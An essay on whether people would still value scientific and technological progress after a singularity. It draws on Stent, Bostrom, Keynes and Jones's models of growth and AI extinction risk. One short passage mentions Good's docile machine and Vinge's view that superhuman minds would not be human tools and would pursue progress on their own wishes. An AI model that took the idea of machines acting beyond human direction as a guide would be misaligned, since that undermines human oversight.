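# Whether technological progress would still be valued after a singularity, and how backlash and stagnation are related

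## What it would mean for progress to stop being valued

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines exceed human intelligence and drive technical change far faster than people could. Most writing on the subject concerns whether such a period will come, how soon, and whether humanity would survive it. Fewer writers discuss what the survivors would want. Suppose that machines come to do most work and research, that this transition goes well, and that nearly everyone ends up with enough of everything. People might still want more science and technology, lose interest in it, or turn against it. If they turned against it and technical capability stopped growing, their hostility could be either a cause of the halt or a result of it.

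In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a gifted baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and cheaper successor. He expected medicine and other fields to then advance enormously from one month to the next, and thought that human scientists "might have to take a back seat". Good gave the argument its usual form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that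 it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He expected human invention to become unnecessary, but did not predict that invention would stop or that people would no longer want it.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word "singularity" its present sense. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that once minds greater than human ones drive progress, they will also create still greater minds, on a still shorter time scale. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. In the future he described without a singularity, engineers fail to automate the growing complexity of their designs, hardware performance levels off, and the world enters an apparent golden age that is also an end of progress. With superhuman minds, the best case is a golden age in which progress continues. In both futures, whether progress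 continues depends on the supply of intelligence and very little on what people want.

More recent versions of the idea tend to describe the singularity's arrival less dramatically. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They count scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances as part of that progress.

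"Progress" here means growth in scientific knowledge and technical capability, whether or not life gets better as a result. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) prefers "technological development" because "progress" suggests improvement, and it is far from a conceptual truth that more capability makes things go better. If progress meant improvement by definition, hardly anyone could oppose it, so the definition would already settle whether people might come to reject it.

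### Finished, ignored or refused

Three quite different states of affairs could lead an observer to conclude that a future society had done with progress.

Progress might end because there is little left to invent. This would happen at technological maturity, when a civilisation has attained nearly every capability that physics allows. Its members could still be as curious as any people before them.

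Progress might instead continue while people ignore it. Machines would go on proving theorems and designing medicines, and people would use the medicines without taking any interest in the theorems. Today, such widespread indifference would slow research, because people carry it out and vote to fund it. Once machines do the research, public indifference would not necessarily slow it.

Or people might refuse progress and stop it, by law, by custom or by force, with a great deal still undiscovered.

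Stagnation is a long period in which technical capability grows little or not at all. It can happen because a science is finished, because it is forbidden, or because hardware reaches a limit nobody chose, as in Vinge's hardware plateau. Measuring capability alone would not distinguish these cases. Backlash is organised or widespread hostility to a technology, or to science in general, that is strong enough to affect its use or development. A society can have plenty of backlash without stagnation if hostility holds back one technology while the rest advance, and it can stagnate without any backlash.

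### Value for use and value for its own sake

People can value progress for different reasons. A thing has instrumental value when it is good for what it brings, as a vaccine is good because it protects health, and final value when it is good for its own sake. Someone who would want to know how stars form even if the knowledge never led to anything values that knowledge for its own sake.

Philosophers used to treat final value and intrinsic value as the same thing. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, separate them. A thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, while its final value is its value as an end. Korsgaard, in *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, had already complained that philosophers conflate the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goods with the contrast between ends and means. The distinction matters here because people can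 value something for its own sake partly because of its relation to other things. For example, a mathematician may value a proof for its own sake, partly because a human found it or because nobody had found it before. If a machine finds the same proof first, the proof lacks something the mathematician cared about, even though its content is unchanged.

People who want progress for food, comfort and health will value each further advance less as they come to have those things. They may still value it somewhat, since even a rich society may fear disease, death or a rival. Final value doesn't depend on unmet needs, so abundance need not reduce it. A prediction that abundance will end the desire for progress therefore rests on the assumption that most people who support science today support it for what it delivers.

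Whether something is valuable is also a separate question from whether people value it. People can stay attached to research that no longer benefits them, or neglect research that would save their lives. The question here is mainly what people would actually care about, but some writers argue about what people would have good reason to care about, and switch between the two without saying so.

### Whose valuing counts

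Individuals influence progress as voters, as buyers and, for now, as scientists. But a minority can do all the science even if the majority does not care about it, so opinion surveys alone cannot show whether progress would continue. Governments fund research and can ban it, though only where they have power, and a government that does not value knowledge may still want better weapons than its neighbour.

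AI systems make it harder to say whose attitude to progress would matter. Good's machine is docile, so human wishes would still determine what it works on after the singularity. Vinge denied that such a machine would be humankind's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits. If he was right, progress after the singularity would depend on whether the machines want to keep discovering things, regardless of human enthusiasm or disgust.

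A machine's interests would come partly from documents that companies write. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, describes in detail the values and behaviour it intends for its AI model, Claude. Anthropic concedes that the model's behaviour may not always match the text. The company uses "good values" to mean care and practical wisdom rather than a fixed list of correct values. So one could not tell from the document alone how much a successor of Claude would care about physics if nobody asked it to do any.

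### The completion conjecture

Very few of these parties would have to keep going for technological progress to reach completion, if what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture is true. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

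Bostrom's reason for the conjecture is that the order of research matters less in the long run than it seems to. An unfunded field still benefits from better instruments and theory elsewhere. Either an indirect route leads to the neglected capability, or general advances make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to reach with any amount of work. Or it might depend on one particular technology that nobody ever happens to develop, even though research in general continues.

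The conjecture assumes only that development efforts do not effectively cease, which does not require enthusiasm, public support, or even many researchers. It therefore implies that if some important and attainable capability is never attained, those efforts must have effectively ceased at some point. Widespread boredom would not be enough to end them, because every person and machine would have to stop. But as Bostrom says, obtaining a capability does not mean using it, so a society could reach technological maturity and leave much of what it had learned unused.

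Bostrom lists four difficulties for anyone who expects humanity to decide to stop technological progress. Unwillingness to continue would have to become strong enough to overcome what looks like an inexorable process. The decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement. It would have to last for tens of thousands of years and beyond. And the means of achieving all this, such as worldwide surveillance or technology for controlling minds, would have to leave human life similar enough that the result still counted as a plateau at roughly the human condition. He concludes that a lasting plateau is relatively unlikely, but grants that a very stable political system might maintain one.

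Bostrom counts such an outcome among the worst that could happen. He defines an existential disaster as one that either annihilates intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtails its potential for desirable development. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), a later paper of his, sorts existential risks into four classes. One is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. A civilisation that stopped inventing because it had reached maturity would therefore be stagnant in the ordinary sense but not in Bostrom's. If people permanently gave up research and lived contentedly, their fate could still fall in the same broad category as extinction, provided the development they gave up would have been desirable. Anyone who thinks a contented plateau is good enough will dispute that further development would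 have been desirable, and facts about technology can't settle that disagreement.

### Three forecasts from 1998

An early disagreement about this took place in 1998 in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a written symposium on Vinge's essay organised by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed on an email list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson also invited the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, who had predicted an end of progress in the 1960s, but Stent did not contribute. Most contributors wrote about whether a singularity would happen and whether anyone could foresee what would follow. Three touched on how people would feel about it.

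Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, expected most of humanity to take no part in a singularity. A small group might pull ahead, but it would still have to protect its food and power supplies from "outraged humanity", because envy is eternal. Vinge answered that the group would soon have its own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. If so, they could do little to harm it by attacking those supplies. Benford also wrote that the bulk of humanity would barely be aware of what had happened, which fits poorly with his prediction of outrage. Envy is also not quite the same as opposition to progress, since an envious person may just as well want a share of what the leaders have as want to pull them down.

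Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, predicted nearly the opposite. He thought science would become a major pastime for a very long-lived population, pursued for its own sake by ordinary people as well as gifted ones, if only as informed spectators. He admitted that this strained credulity. He thought few adults now take up mathematics or the violin because life is too short: people spend a quarter of it learning the basics, lose another quarter or more to failing health, and regard late efforts as futile. He may be right, but it may also be that most people have never much wanted to learn mathematics, and longer lives would not change that. Broderick is right, though, that watching discovery is different from making discoveries, and that people might enjoy watching even after machines have taken over the work.

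Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and writer on the future, described a process of growth that does not require anyone to love progress. People demand solutions to old problems, and the new products that meet this demand create new problems and possibilities, which create new demand. In his account, growth may have begun with the curiosity of a few problem-solvers, but many groups now earn their living by keeping it going, and some luddites earn theirs by opposing it. Sandberg did not think the process must run forever. He pointed to population growth, which slowed once parents had better prospects and no longer needed many children to support them in old age. The incentives behind technological growth could weaken in a similar way. If machines do the work and people no longer live by their jobs, one of the groups with a stake in continued growth disappears, although the owners of the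 machines may remain.

The three forecasts were short comments, and none rested on much data. But they show how much a prediction depends on what the forecaster thinks drives progress, whether curiosity, need, profit or rivalry.

### Five views and three questions

Later writers have developed these hunches into five main views of what would happen:

- Success would remove the wish for progress, because people who are safe and comfortable no longer strive.
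- Human discovery would lose its point, because machines would do it better, whether or not people still admired the results.
- People would turn against technology, out of fear, resentment or a sense of loss.
- Groups opposed to change would come to dominate, perhaps through lock-in, a state in which the values or rulers of one time stay in force for a very long time.
- Progress would continue whatever people felt, because rivalry or the machines themselves would carry it on.

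These views are compatible to some extent, since human discovery could lose its point while progress continued at full speed. But they differ on three questions of fact. The first is whether societies have ever given up a useful technology and kept to that decision. If they have, a lasting refusal is more plausible than Bostrom's four difficulties suggest. If they have not, the view that progress would continue regardless becomes much stronger. The second is whether backlash causes stagnation or stagnation causes backlash. A society whose economy has stopped growing may turn on its scientists because they no longer deliver. In that case, hostility would be a symptom of stagnation, and rapid growth after a singularity might prevent it. The third is whether people care less about progress as they become richer and safer. The view that success removes the wish for progress depends on this being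 true, while Broderick's crowds of amateur scientists are plausible only if it is false.

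## The view that success removes the wish for progress

Gunther Stent, whom Hanson had hoped to include in his symposium, developed this view most fully. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), he took the hippies outside his Berkeley laboratory as an early example of how most people would soon live. He thought progress limits itself, because the security it gives people keeps them from acquiring the drive that produced it.

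Stent argued that people who are short of food or money need power over the events around them, and that they grow up with what he called, borrowing from Nietzsche, a will to power. He meant a desire to master the outside world for one's own ends, and he called anyone who has it "Faustian man". Such people clear land, build machines and do experiments, and progress is the sum of what they achieve. Progress then makes life safer. But parents pass on the will to power through how they raise their children, and Stent believed that parents in secure homes pass on less of it. Each generation therefore strives a little less than the one before, until too few people care to keep progress going. He dated the start of the decline to the nineteenth century, when industry was making Western societies richer and liberal democracy was making their citizens safer.

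Two Caltech professors, Dickerson and Max Delbrück, reviewed the book side by side when it came out. Delbrück, a biologist who had trained Stent, thought it bold and important. In his summary, Stent held that progress had been speeding up for many millennia, but that people formed the idea of progress only about two hundred years ago, when it first became noticeable within a single lifetime. Stent thought the acceleration had to reach an upper limit, and that this limit was only decades away. He therefore predicted an abrupt end to progress, which people then alive might see.

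In the society Stent foresaw, a minority would keep enough of the old drive to maintain the technology on which everyone depended. Others, like the beatniks of the 1950s, would mostly have no jobs but would still take an interest in the world and seek sensual pleasure. A third group, like the hippies, would hardly distinguish reality from imagination. Stent compared this society to Polynesia, by which he meant a life of ease without ambition. The comparison reflects European daydreams about the islands more than it does the Polynesians, who found and settled them by sailing thousands of kilometres across open ocean.

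The minority who still work are a weak point in Stent's theory. If Bostrom's completion conjecture is right, a few determined researchers are enough to carry technology to its limit, and people who still have the will to power have no obvious reason to limit themselves to maintenance. Stent's account of upbringing cannot explain why they would, so he also had to claim that little worth discovering would be left.

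### Whether the sciences were running out of questions

Stent argued that once people had overcome hunger, cold and disease, further research would become less and less useful. He also expected little to remain for people who were merely curious. Chemistry and biology, he thought, had no deep problems left or soon would have none. Physics had no natural end, but its experiments were becoming too expensive, and physicists were less and less clear about what they were trying to find out. He took Gödel's incompleteness theorem to show that mathematics was endless too, but he doubted that evolution had equipped human brains for the mathematics to come. As results in every field grew more abstract, he argued, they would mean less to people, who would then care less about seeking more.

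Richard Dickerson, a physical chemist, complained in his review that Stent gave opposite reasons for the same conclusion, with some sciences at a dead end because their subject matter was finite and physics because its subject matter was infinite. This is a little unfair, since one field can run out of questions while another becomes too costly to pursue. But Dickerson was right that Stent's argument left almost no condition in which a science would count as healthy.

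Like Stent, the geneticist Bentley Glass thought biology was nearly complete. Time reported that Glass, at the end of his term as president of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, told the association that the laws of life were finite in number and that his own generation had discovered them for all time.

Biologists soon made these statements look rash. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore found enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, the reverse of the usual direction. In 1977 two groups discovered that the genes of higher organisms come in pieces, separated by stretches that the cell cuts out. Biologists then found that RNA can act as a catalyst as well as a messenger, and later that it can silence genes. By 2012 Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier had made a tool for editing DNA out of a bacterial defence against viruses. None of this overturned the basic account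 of heredity, in which DNA carries the information and cells copy it, and Stent could have said so in reply. But that defence makes his forecast much less interesting, because if a problem stops being deep as soon as someone has the outline of an answer, every successful science runs out of deep problems.

Sydney Brenner, who had worked with Stent at Cambridge, made a better objection in a 1994 interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections. In the 1960s he too had believed that molecular biology was solved in outline and the rest was routine. He had since concluded that "routine work itself generates its important problems", which nobody can see in advance. Biologists had thought DNA replication solved at least ten times, and each solution raised questions about further components, such as the machinery that corrects copying errors.

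Brenner granted that a field loses something when it is no longer a mystery, and compared joining it late to becoming a Christian after everyone else has converted. Stent had lived through the same change. In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Stent (1998) recalled Delbrück telling his students in 1949, four years before the discovery of the double helix, that he was already losing interest in the gene and that the brain would be the harder problem. By the late 1960s, Stent wrote, success had killed the romantic sort of molecular biology, and a mass academic and industrial movement had taken its place. A few pioneers grew bored and moved on, including Stent, who turned to the nervous system of the leech, but far more people than before took up molecular biology. If the public's wish for progress had been fading, the field should have shrunk when the pioneers left.

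The autobiography also gives a reason to doubt that science depends on one drive. Stent had the insecure youth that his theory calls for, having escaped from Nazi Germany at fourteen across a snow-covered border. Yet he described his own curiosity about nature as weak. He liked laboratory life, the travel and the conversation, and above all having something to tell his colleagues. He doubted that he would have done any science if he had been alone like Robinson Crusoe. Security need not weaken a wish for company and an audience, because that wish has little to do with hunger or danger.

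Stent's forecast held up better in physics. The theory of elementary particles that physicists completed in the 1970s has survived nearly every test, and the cost of testing it did become a serious obstacle, as when the United States Congress cancelled a huge accelerator, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993. The science journalist John Horgan, whose book *The End of Science* (1996) grew out of his reading of Stent, generalized from cases like this. His *Why I Think Science Is Ending* argues that past success is the greatest barrier to further discovery. In his view, researchers already have an essentially true map and history of the physical world, so mostly detail and application remain. His later Scientific American article, *Was I Wrong about "The End of Science"?*, maintains that no discovery had refuted him, though the finding in the late 1990s that the expansion of the universe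 is accelerating came closest.

But Horgan's scientists still want to make discoveries. In his account, the most ambitious of them want revolutions so badly that they turn to speculation no experiment can check, such as superstring theory, when experiments can no longer supply any. He may be wrong about superstrings, or about how much remains to be discovered. Even if he is right, these scientists are almost the opposite of the contented islanders in Stent's book, because they still want something they can no longer get. The physicist Philip Anderson warned that such pessimism could be self-fulfilling. A public that believes science is over has less reason to fund it.

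### Dickerson's farmers

Dickerson's main reply was that Stent had overlooked the one earlier change of comparable size, the invention of farming in the Middle East around 9000 BC. In his account, farming also freed people from a full-time struggle for food. He imagined how the change might have looked at the time to a scholar of hunting who admires the courage and intelligence of the chase. The scholar's own discoveries help people to pen animals and sow seed, which appals him. He predicts that the children of the new affluence will lose the will to hunt and waste their leisure on pleasure.

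Dickerson supposed that a few early farmers probably did grow their crops and then rest for the remainder of the year, but most traded their surplus for things they could not make. This trade supported full-time craftsmen, and cities and writing followed. The scholar of hunting could not have predicted any of this, because he could imagine the new freedom only as the absence of what he valued. Dickerson thought Stent was making the same mistake about what people would do after the scientific revolution ended. Dickerson also doubted that economic pressure alone makes people inventive. He argued that curiosity helps a species to survive, so natural selection would have favoured it, and a few generations of comfort would not remove it.

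The reply shows well that people can use leisure in ways nobody has thought of, but it has two faults as a test of Stent's theory. First, later studies of ancient skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and sicker than the hunters before them, and a bad harvest could still kill them. Second, much of the surplus from farming went to rulers and priests, and most people stayed poor. Stent could therefore say that insecurity had continued, and with it the will to power, because no large society had yet been safe in the sense he meant.

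The other fault is in Dickerson's account of what followed. After the first plants and animals were domesticated, he wrote, farm technology changed little, and as late as 1700 most people's lives would not have seemed strange to a Neolithic farmer. He suggested that the idea of progress may apply only to short bursts such as the Neolithic and scientific revolutions. If so, a burst of invention can end in thousands of years of slow change, even among people who are still curious and far from comfortable. This weakens Stent's explanation of why progress stops but gives some support to his prediction that it will.

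Natural selection may well have made people curious, but that does not settle the matter either, because people can satisfy curiosity with gossip, games or travel. Surveys and studies of people freed from need can provide better evidence than prehistory of whether secure people direct much of their curiosity towards science.

### Stationary wealth and the end of history

More than a century before Stent, John Stuart Mill considered a society with enough wealth and expected it to be good for the mind. Earlier economists dreaded the stationary state, in which capital and population stop growing. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill welcomed it, provided that people limited their numbers and shared wealth fairly. He disliked the idea that struggling to get ahead was the normal human condition. He wrote that a stationary economy "implies no stationary state of human improvement".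 People would have as much room as ever for learning and moral progress, and would be more likely to use it once getting ahead no longer took up all their attention. Even industrial invention could continue, but new machines would shorten the working day instead of adding to output.

Mill and Stent both assumed that people would be secure, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Stent thought struggle creates the energy that people put into discovery, while Mill thought it uses that energy up. Neither had much evidence. But Mill distinguished economic growth from technical progress, which forecasts of stagnation often conflate. An economy can stop growing while technical capability, and therefore progress in the sense used here, keeps improving.

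In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high, and that, without major wars or much population growth, the problem of meeting basic needs would be solved or nearly solved. He thought a fifteen-hour week would satisfy people's remaining wish to work. But because evolution and long habit had fitted people for the struggle to subsist, he feared something like a general nervous breakdown when it ended. This is close to Stent's view, except that Keynes worried people would have too much drive for their new circumstances. He also hoped they would come to see the love of money as a slightly disgusting illness, though he did not say this about the love of knowledge.

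Keynes was roughly right about income, but full-time workers in rich countries still work more than twice the hours he predicted. He named one likely reason himself when he wrote that, besides the needs people feel whatever their neighbours have, there are needs they satisfy only by feeling superior to others, and that these may have no limit. He underestimated the importance of these needs, or failed to foresee how many new things people would want.

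A more pessimistic line of thought began with the Russian-born philosopher Alexandre Kojève, who lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. Kojève thought history consisted of people fighting for recognition and transforming nature through work. It would end when everyone recognised everyone else as an equal and nobody had a reason to change the world further. In a note to his published lectures, he first said that wars and philosophy would then disappear, while art, love and play could remain. In the second edition he withdrew this and said that people with nothing to strive for would become animals again, building and making music as birds build nests and cicadas sing. He thought they would be content, but he distinguished this from being happy.

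A visit to Japan in 1959 made Kojève reconsider again. He decided that the Japanese upper classes had lived for centuries without history in his sense, yet had remained thoroughly human by devoting themselves to the tea ceremony, Noh theatre and flower arranging, which they practised with great discipline and no practical purpose. His picture of Japan is peculiar, but it adds a possibility that Stent left out. Science could survive the end of need as a demanding art that people practise for its form and for the standing it brings.

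Francis Fukuyama, an American political scientist, took up Kojève's idea in *The End of History?* (1989), which argued that liberal democracy might have no serious rivals left. A reviewer for the magazine Reason said Horgan's book echoed both Fukuyama and Stent. Yet Fukuyama expected technology to continue after history ended. He thought the world would be a sad place without art or philosophy, in which people spent their time on economic calculation, consumer demands and "the endless solving of technical problems". They would lose the willingness to risk their lives for an idea. He suspected that boredom might eventually drive some of them to restart history.

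In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Fukuyama accepted what he considered the strongest criticism of his thesis, that history cannot end unless science does. New biotechnology might change human nature, and with it the wants that liberal democracy is supposed to satisfy. Stent faces a similar difficulty, because his Polynesia stays contented only if the working minority never discovers anything that unsettles it.

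### What a year of life is worth to the rich

Stent's theory requires people's characters to change, but in *Life and Growth*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2011) described how wealth could slow growth even if people's tastes stay the same. Some inventions kill people and others save them, so Jones asked how much economic growth a society should choose once it takes the deaths into account. The answer depends mainly on how quickly additional goods lose their value to someone who already has plenty.

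An example shows how this works. Let c be a person's yearly consumption, with c = 1 for the average American today. Suppose that a year of life gives the person utility of

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

and that being dead gives zero. Utility is then 6 at c = 1 and 6.9 at c = 10, and no amount of consumption ever brings it to 7. A tenfold increase adds 0.9, and everything that could possibly come after it adds less than 0.1.

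The value of a year of life in goods is its utility divided by the utility of one additional unit of goods. For this function an additional unit gives 1/c², so a year of life is worth 7c² − c units, which is 7c − 1 times the person's yearly consumption. At c = 1 the ratio is 6. Jones uses the same starting point for the United States, where he puts consumption at about $40,000 a year and the value of a year of life at about $250,000. At c = 10 the ratio is 69, so a person who consumes ten times as much values a year of life at 115 times as many goods.

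With logarithmic utility, by contrast, u(c) = 6 + ln c has no ceiling, and a year of life is worth 6 + ln c times yearly consumption. That ratio rises only from 6 to about 8.3 when consumption rises tenfold from c = 1.

| Consumption (today = 1) | Utility, 7 − 1/c | Year of life, in years of consumption | Year of life with logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 69 | 8.3 |
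| 100 | 6.99 | 699 | 10.6 |

In Jones's simplest model, each generation chooses how fast to grow, and faster growth raises the death rate. Suppose each additional 1 per cent of consumption adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. People should accept that trade only while a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. With u(c) = 7 − 1/c, they reach that limit when they are only 57 per cent richer than Americans are today. With logarithmic utility, they reach it when they are about 55 times richer. If the value of additional goods falls more slowly still, people go on accepting the risk for ever.

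These people would still take the additional consumption if it carried no risk, and they have not become lazy or hostile to technology. But they would now lose many good years by dying, and another car or a larger house adds almost nothing to any of those years. Jones calls safety a luxury good, meaning that people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer.

They would want medicine very much for the same reason. In the example, someone with fifty years left at today's consumption can expect 300 units of utility, if future years count as much as present ones. Unlimited consumption would raise the total to 350, and so would eight years and four months of additional life at today's standard of living. Stent expected research to lose its use as people overcame disease, but in Jones's account, people will pay more to postpone death from the remaining causes as they become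 richer.

In Jones's fuller model, scientists choose between working on ideas that raise consumption and ideas that save lives. As the society grows richer, preventable deaths become rarer, but the value of preventing each one rises. If that value rises fast enough, nearly all scientists end up working on saving lives. Across the parameters Jones considers plausible, consumption still grows at between 33 and 79 per cent of the feasible rate. Growth can stop in the simple model, but here both growth and research continue. An economist who measured only consumption might report near-stagnation in a society making rapid progress in medicine.

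Some evidence points to such a shift. Jones estimated that health accounted for about 7 per cent of American research and development spending in 1960 and about 25 per cent in 2007. The share in a group of rich countries rose from 9 per cent in 1991 to 16 per cent in 2006. As he acknowledged, research may have followed health spending, which could have grown for other reasons. The key assumption, that the value of life rises faster than income, is also uncertain. Two studies of changes over time found it rising about twice as fast, which is close to what the function 7 − 1/c implies. But a review comparing results across many studies found it rising more slowly than income, in which case even logarithmic utility makes people too cautious.

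### New goods and changing tastes

Jones explains why consumption loses its value by asking the reader to imagine eating sushi for breakfast after already having it for lunch, dinner and a midnight snack. The example is persuasive because it concerns more of the same thing, but much of what growth has brought since 1870 was new kinds of goods. A person with ten times the income in 1870 could buy more horses and candles, but not a telephone call or an antibiotic.

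In the worked example, a higher ceiling on utility could represent a new kind of good. Suppose that people at c = 10 invent something that changes their utility from 7 − 1/c to 8 − 1/c. Each year of life is now worth 7.9 instead of 6.9, a gain ten times as large as they would get from unlimited quantities of everything they already had. People who have enough of the existing goods might therefore lose interest in growth but still have strong reasons to want invention. They would also be careful, because losing a better life is worse.

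An economist could object that properly measured consumption already includes new goods, because statisticians try to adjust prices for novelty and quality. If they did this perfectly, the ceiling would apply to new goods too. But the ceiling would then be an assumption about inventions nobody has seen yet, and data on how people value existing goods is weak evidence for it.

Tastes may change as well. Suppose people judge their consumption c against a standard h that rises as everyone gets richer, so that utility is 7 − h/c. When c and h have both risen to 10, utility is back at 6, and a year of life is again worth six years' consumption. People would then want more goods as keenly as they do now, and Jones's reason for choosing safety over growth would disappear. This rising standard, another form of Keynes's need for superiority, would keep people striving without making them better off,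 so a government that cared only about their welfare might reasonably prefer growth to stop.

The function also leaves out any value people place on knowledge for its own sake. Jones was studying economic growth and had no need to include curiosity, but his results therefore treat progress only as a means to goods and longer life. They cannot show that rich people would stop caring about discovery. They also describe the growth that would best serve people with given tastes, which voters and companies might not choose.

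### How much risk from AI would be worth taking

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) applied the same reasoning to a technology that might bring either enormous wealth or human extinction. In his simple model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year it is used. With logarithmic utility, people should use it for forty years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With u(c) = 7 − 1/c, they should stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent chance. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, they should not use it at all with either utility function. Jones made up both risk figures to show how the trade-off works, so the specific answers matter less than how much they change with the risk and the utility function.

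In a second version, the risk comes all at once, when people adopt the AI. Without it, they would have growth of 2 per cent a year and a life expectancy of 100 years. Jones calculated the largest chance of extinction worth accepting in each of two cases, one with 10 per cent growth and the other with a singularity that immediately gives everyone infinite consumption. He then repeated both calculations for an AI that also halves the death rate, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The curvature figure in the table measures how fast additional consumption loses its value. A figure of 1 corresponds to logarithmic utility, and 2 to the function in the example.

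| Curvature of utility | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives doubled | Singularity | Singularity, lives doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Raising utility from 6 to 7 for ever would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14 per cent. But ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, after discounting the future, so the acceptable risk for a singularity is half as large, or 7.1 per cent. Doubling the length of life raises it to about 30 per cent, because additional years add value even though the value of any single year is capped.

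Jones treated a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse than that, and he accepted that their view could lead to lower limits. His model also implies that rich and poor people would disagree, because the poor gain much more from additional consumption and so have more reason to gamble on AI.

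After a successful transition, everyone would be in the rich person's position. At c = 10, with no other growth in prospect, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only about 1.4 per cent. Doubling lifespans again would still justify a much larger risk, at least for a while. With Jones's discounting of the future, and with consumption held constant, people who live for 100 years on average should accept up to a 25 per cent risk to double that. If they already live for 1,000 years, the figure is about 4.5 per cent, because most of the gain lies so far ahead that it hardly counts. Without discounting, it would be 50 per cent in both cases. The economics blog Marginal Revolution responded to Jones's earlier paper in *Will all of economic growth be absorbed into life extension?* (2016), which imagines a society of patient, very long-lived people whose standard of living no longer rises.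 Their patience would matter because impatient people could eventually have enough even of life extension.

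## The view that human discovery loses its point

Stent expected secure people to stop wanting discoveries. But people might still want to make discoveries and find that machines had left none worth making. Science would then advance at least as fast as before, without human scientists. This could happen without any change in human character or any hostility to technology. People might still follow the research, like Broderick's informed spectators.

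### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well, and that machines then do every job. He calls this condition "post-instrumental", meaning that no practical purpose requires human effort. He also expects human nature to become malleable, because the same technology could alter bodies and brains.

The contentious step in the argument is from the end of jobs to the end of all practical effort. Most forecasts of a leisured future assume that people will fill their time with exercise, study and family life. Bostrom replies that people do much of this for the results, and that a shortcut to the result weakens the reason for the activity. People have less reason to jog for health if a drug gives them the same health, or to study physics if a change to the brain would give them the same understanding. He even argues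 that parents who insisted on caring for their child themselves would be acting selfishly if a robot would do it better and never lose its temper. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton, in *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), summarizes the predicament as one in which AI could do almost anything better than a person could, including that person's own self-improvement.

This argument applies easily to research. A biologist who wants a cure, or who only wants to know why cells age, should ask the machines. Only someone who wants to find out by their own effort has a reason to go to the laboratory, and they must refuse the quicker way to do so.

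Bostrom thinks that many purposes would remain. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* arranges them by how strict a person is about what counts as cheating. Someone who objects only to artificial bliss could spend the time appreciating art. Someone who wants effort and the chance of failure could play sports or climb Everest, as people do now even though they could hire a helicopter. Someone who needs to matter to others could compete for a community that cares who wins. Someone who wants a purpose that nobody invented for their benefit could keep a religious fast or honour a dead grandmother's wishes, which a robot can't do for them.

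In this scheme, science is something to contemplate. The reviewer assumes that machines have already made every worthwhile discovery, except perhaps those that need a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. Progress has therefore more or less finished in Bostrom's solved world, and a period in which machines were still making discoveries would come before it. Bostrom suspects that people might eventually run out of profound truths that a human mind can grasp, though they would not exhaust the pleasure of a cup of tea. He does not expect life without further growth to be dull, and compares it to a kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing within fixed rules.

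The reviewer doubts that even games would stay interesting. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully knows who has talent or how best to train. If a computer could predict every lifter's results years ahead, the result would depend on who skipped the fewest training sessions. Research as a pastime would be worse off, because the computer would also have the answer the contestants were looking for. The reviewer preferred Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones without the helpful machines, and wondered whether people might have some of their knowledge erased before entering. A physicist could then forget relativity and try to work it out again, which would feel like a discovery even though someone else had made it first.

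### Whether it matters who gets there first

Harvey Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, grew up believing that making a discovery was one way for a life to go well. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), an essay for the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, he recalls how Robert Falcon Scott reached the South Pole in January 1912 and found that Roald Amundsen had beaten him by a month. A place can be discovered only once. Worthwhile discoveries are scarce in the same way, and machines could use them all up. If discovery is valuable in its own right, Lederman reasons, humankind could suffer an irreparable loss.

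Lederman then rejects the premise. If it turned out that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, nobody would think Fleming's life had been worse, because Fleming relieved a great deal of human suffering and the alien did not. He concludes that discoveries matter for what they bring about: the discoverer's joy, the understanding, and the problems the knowledge solves.
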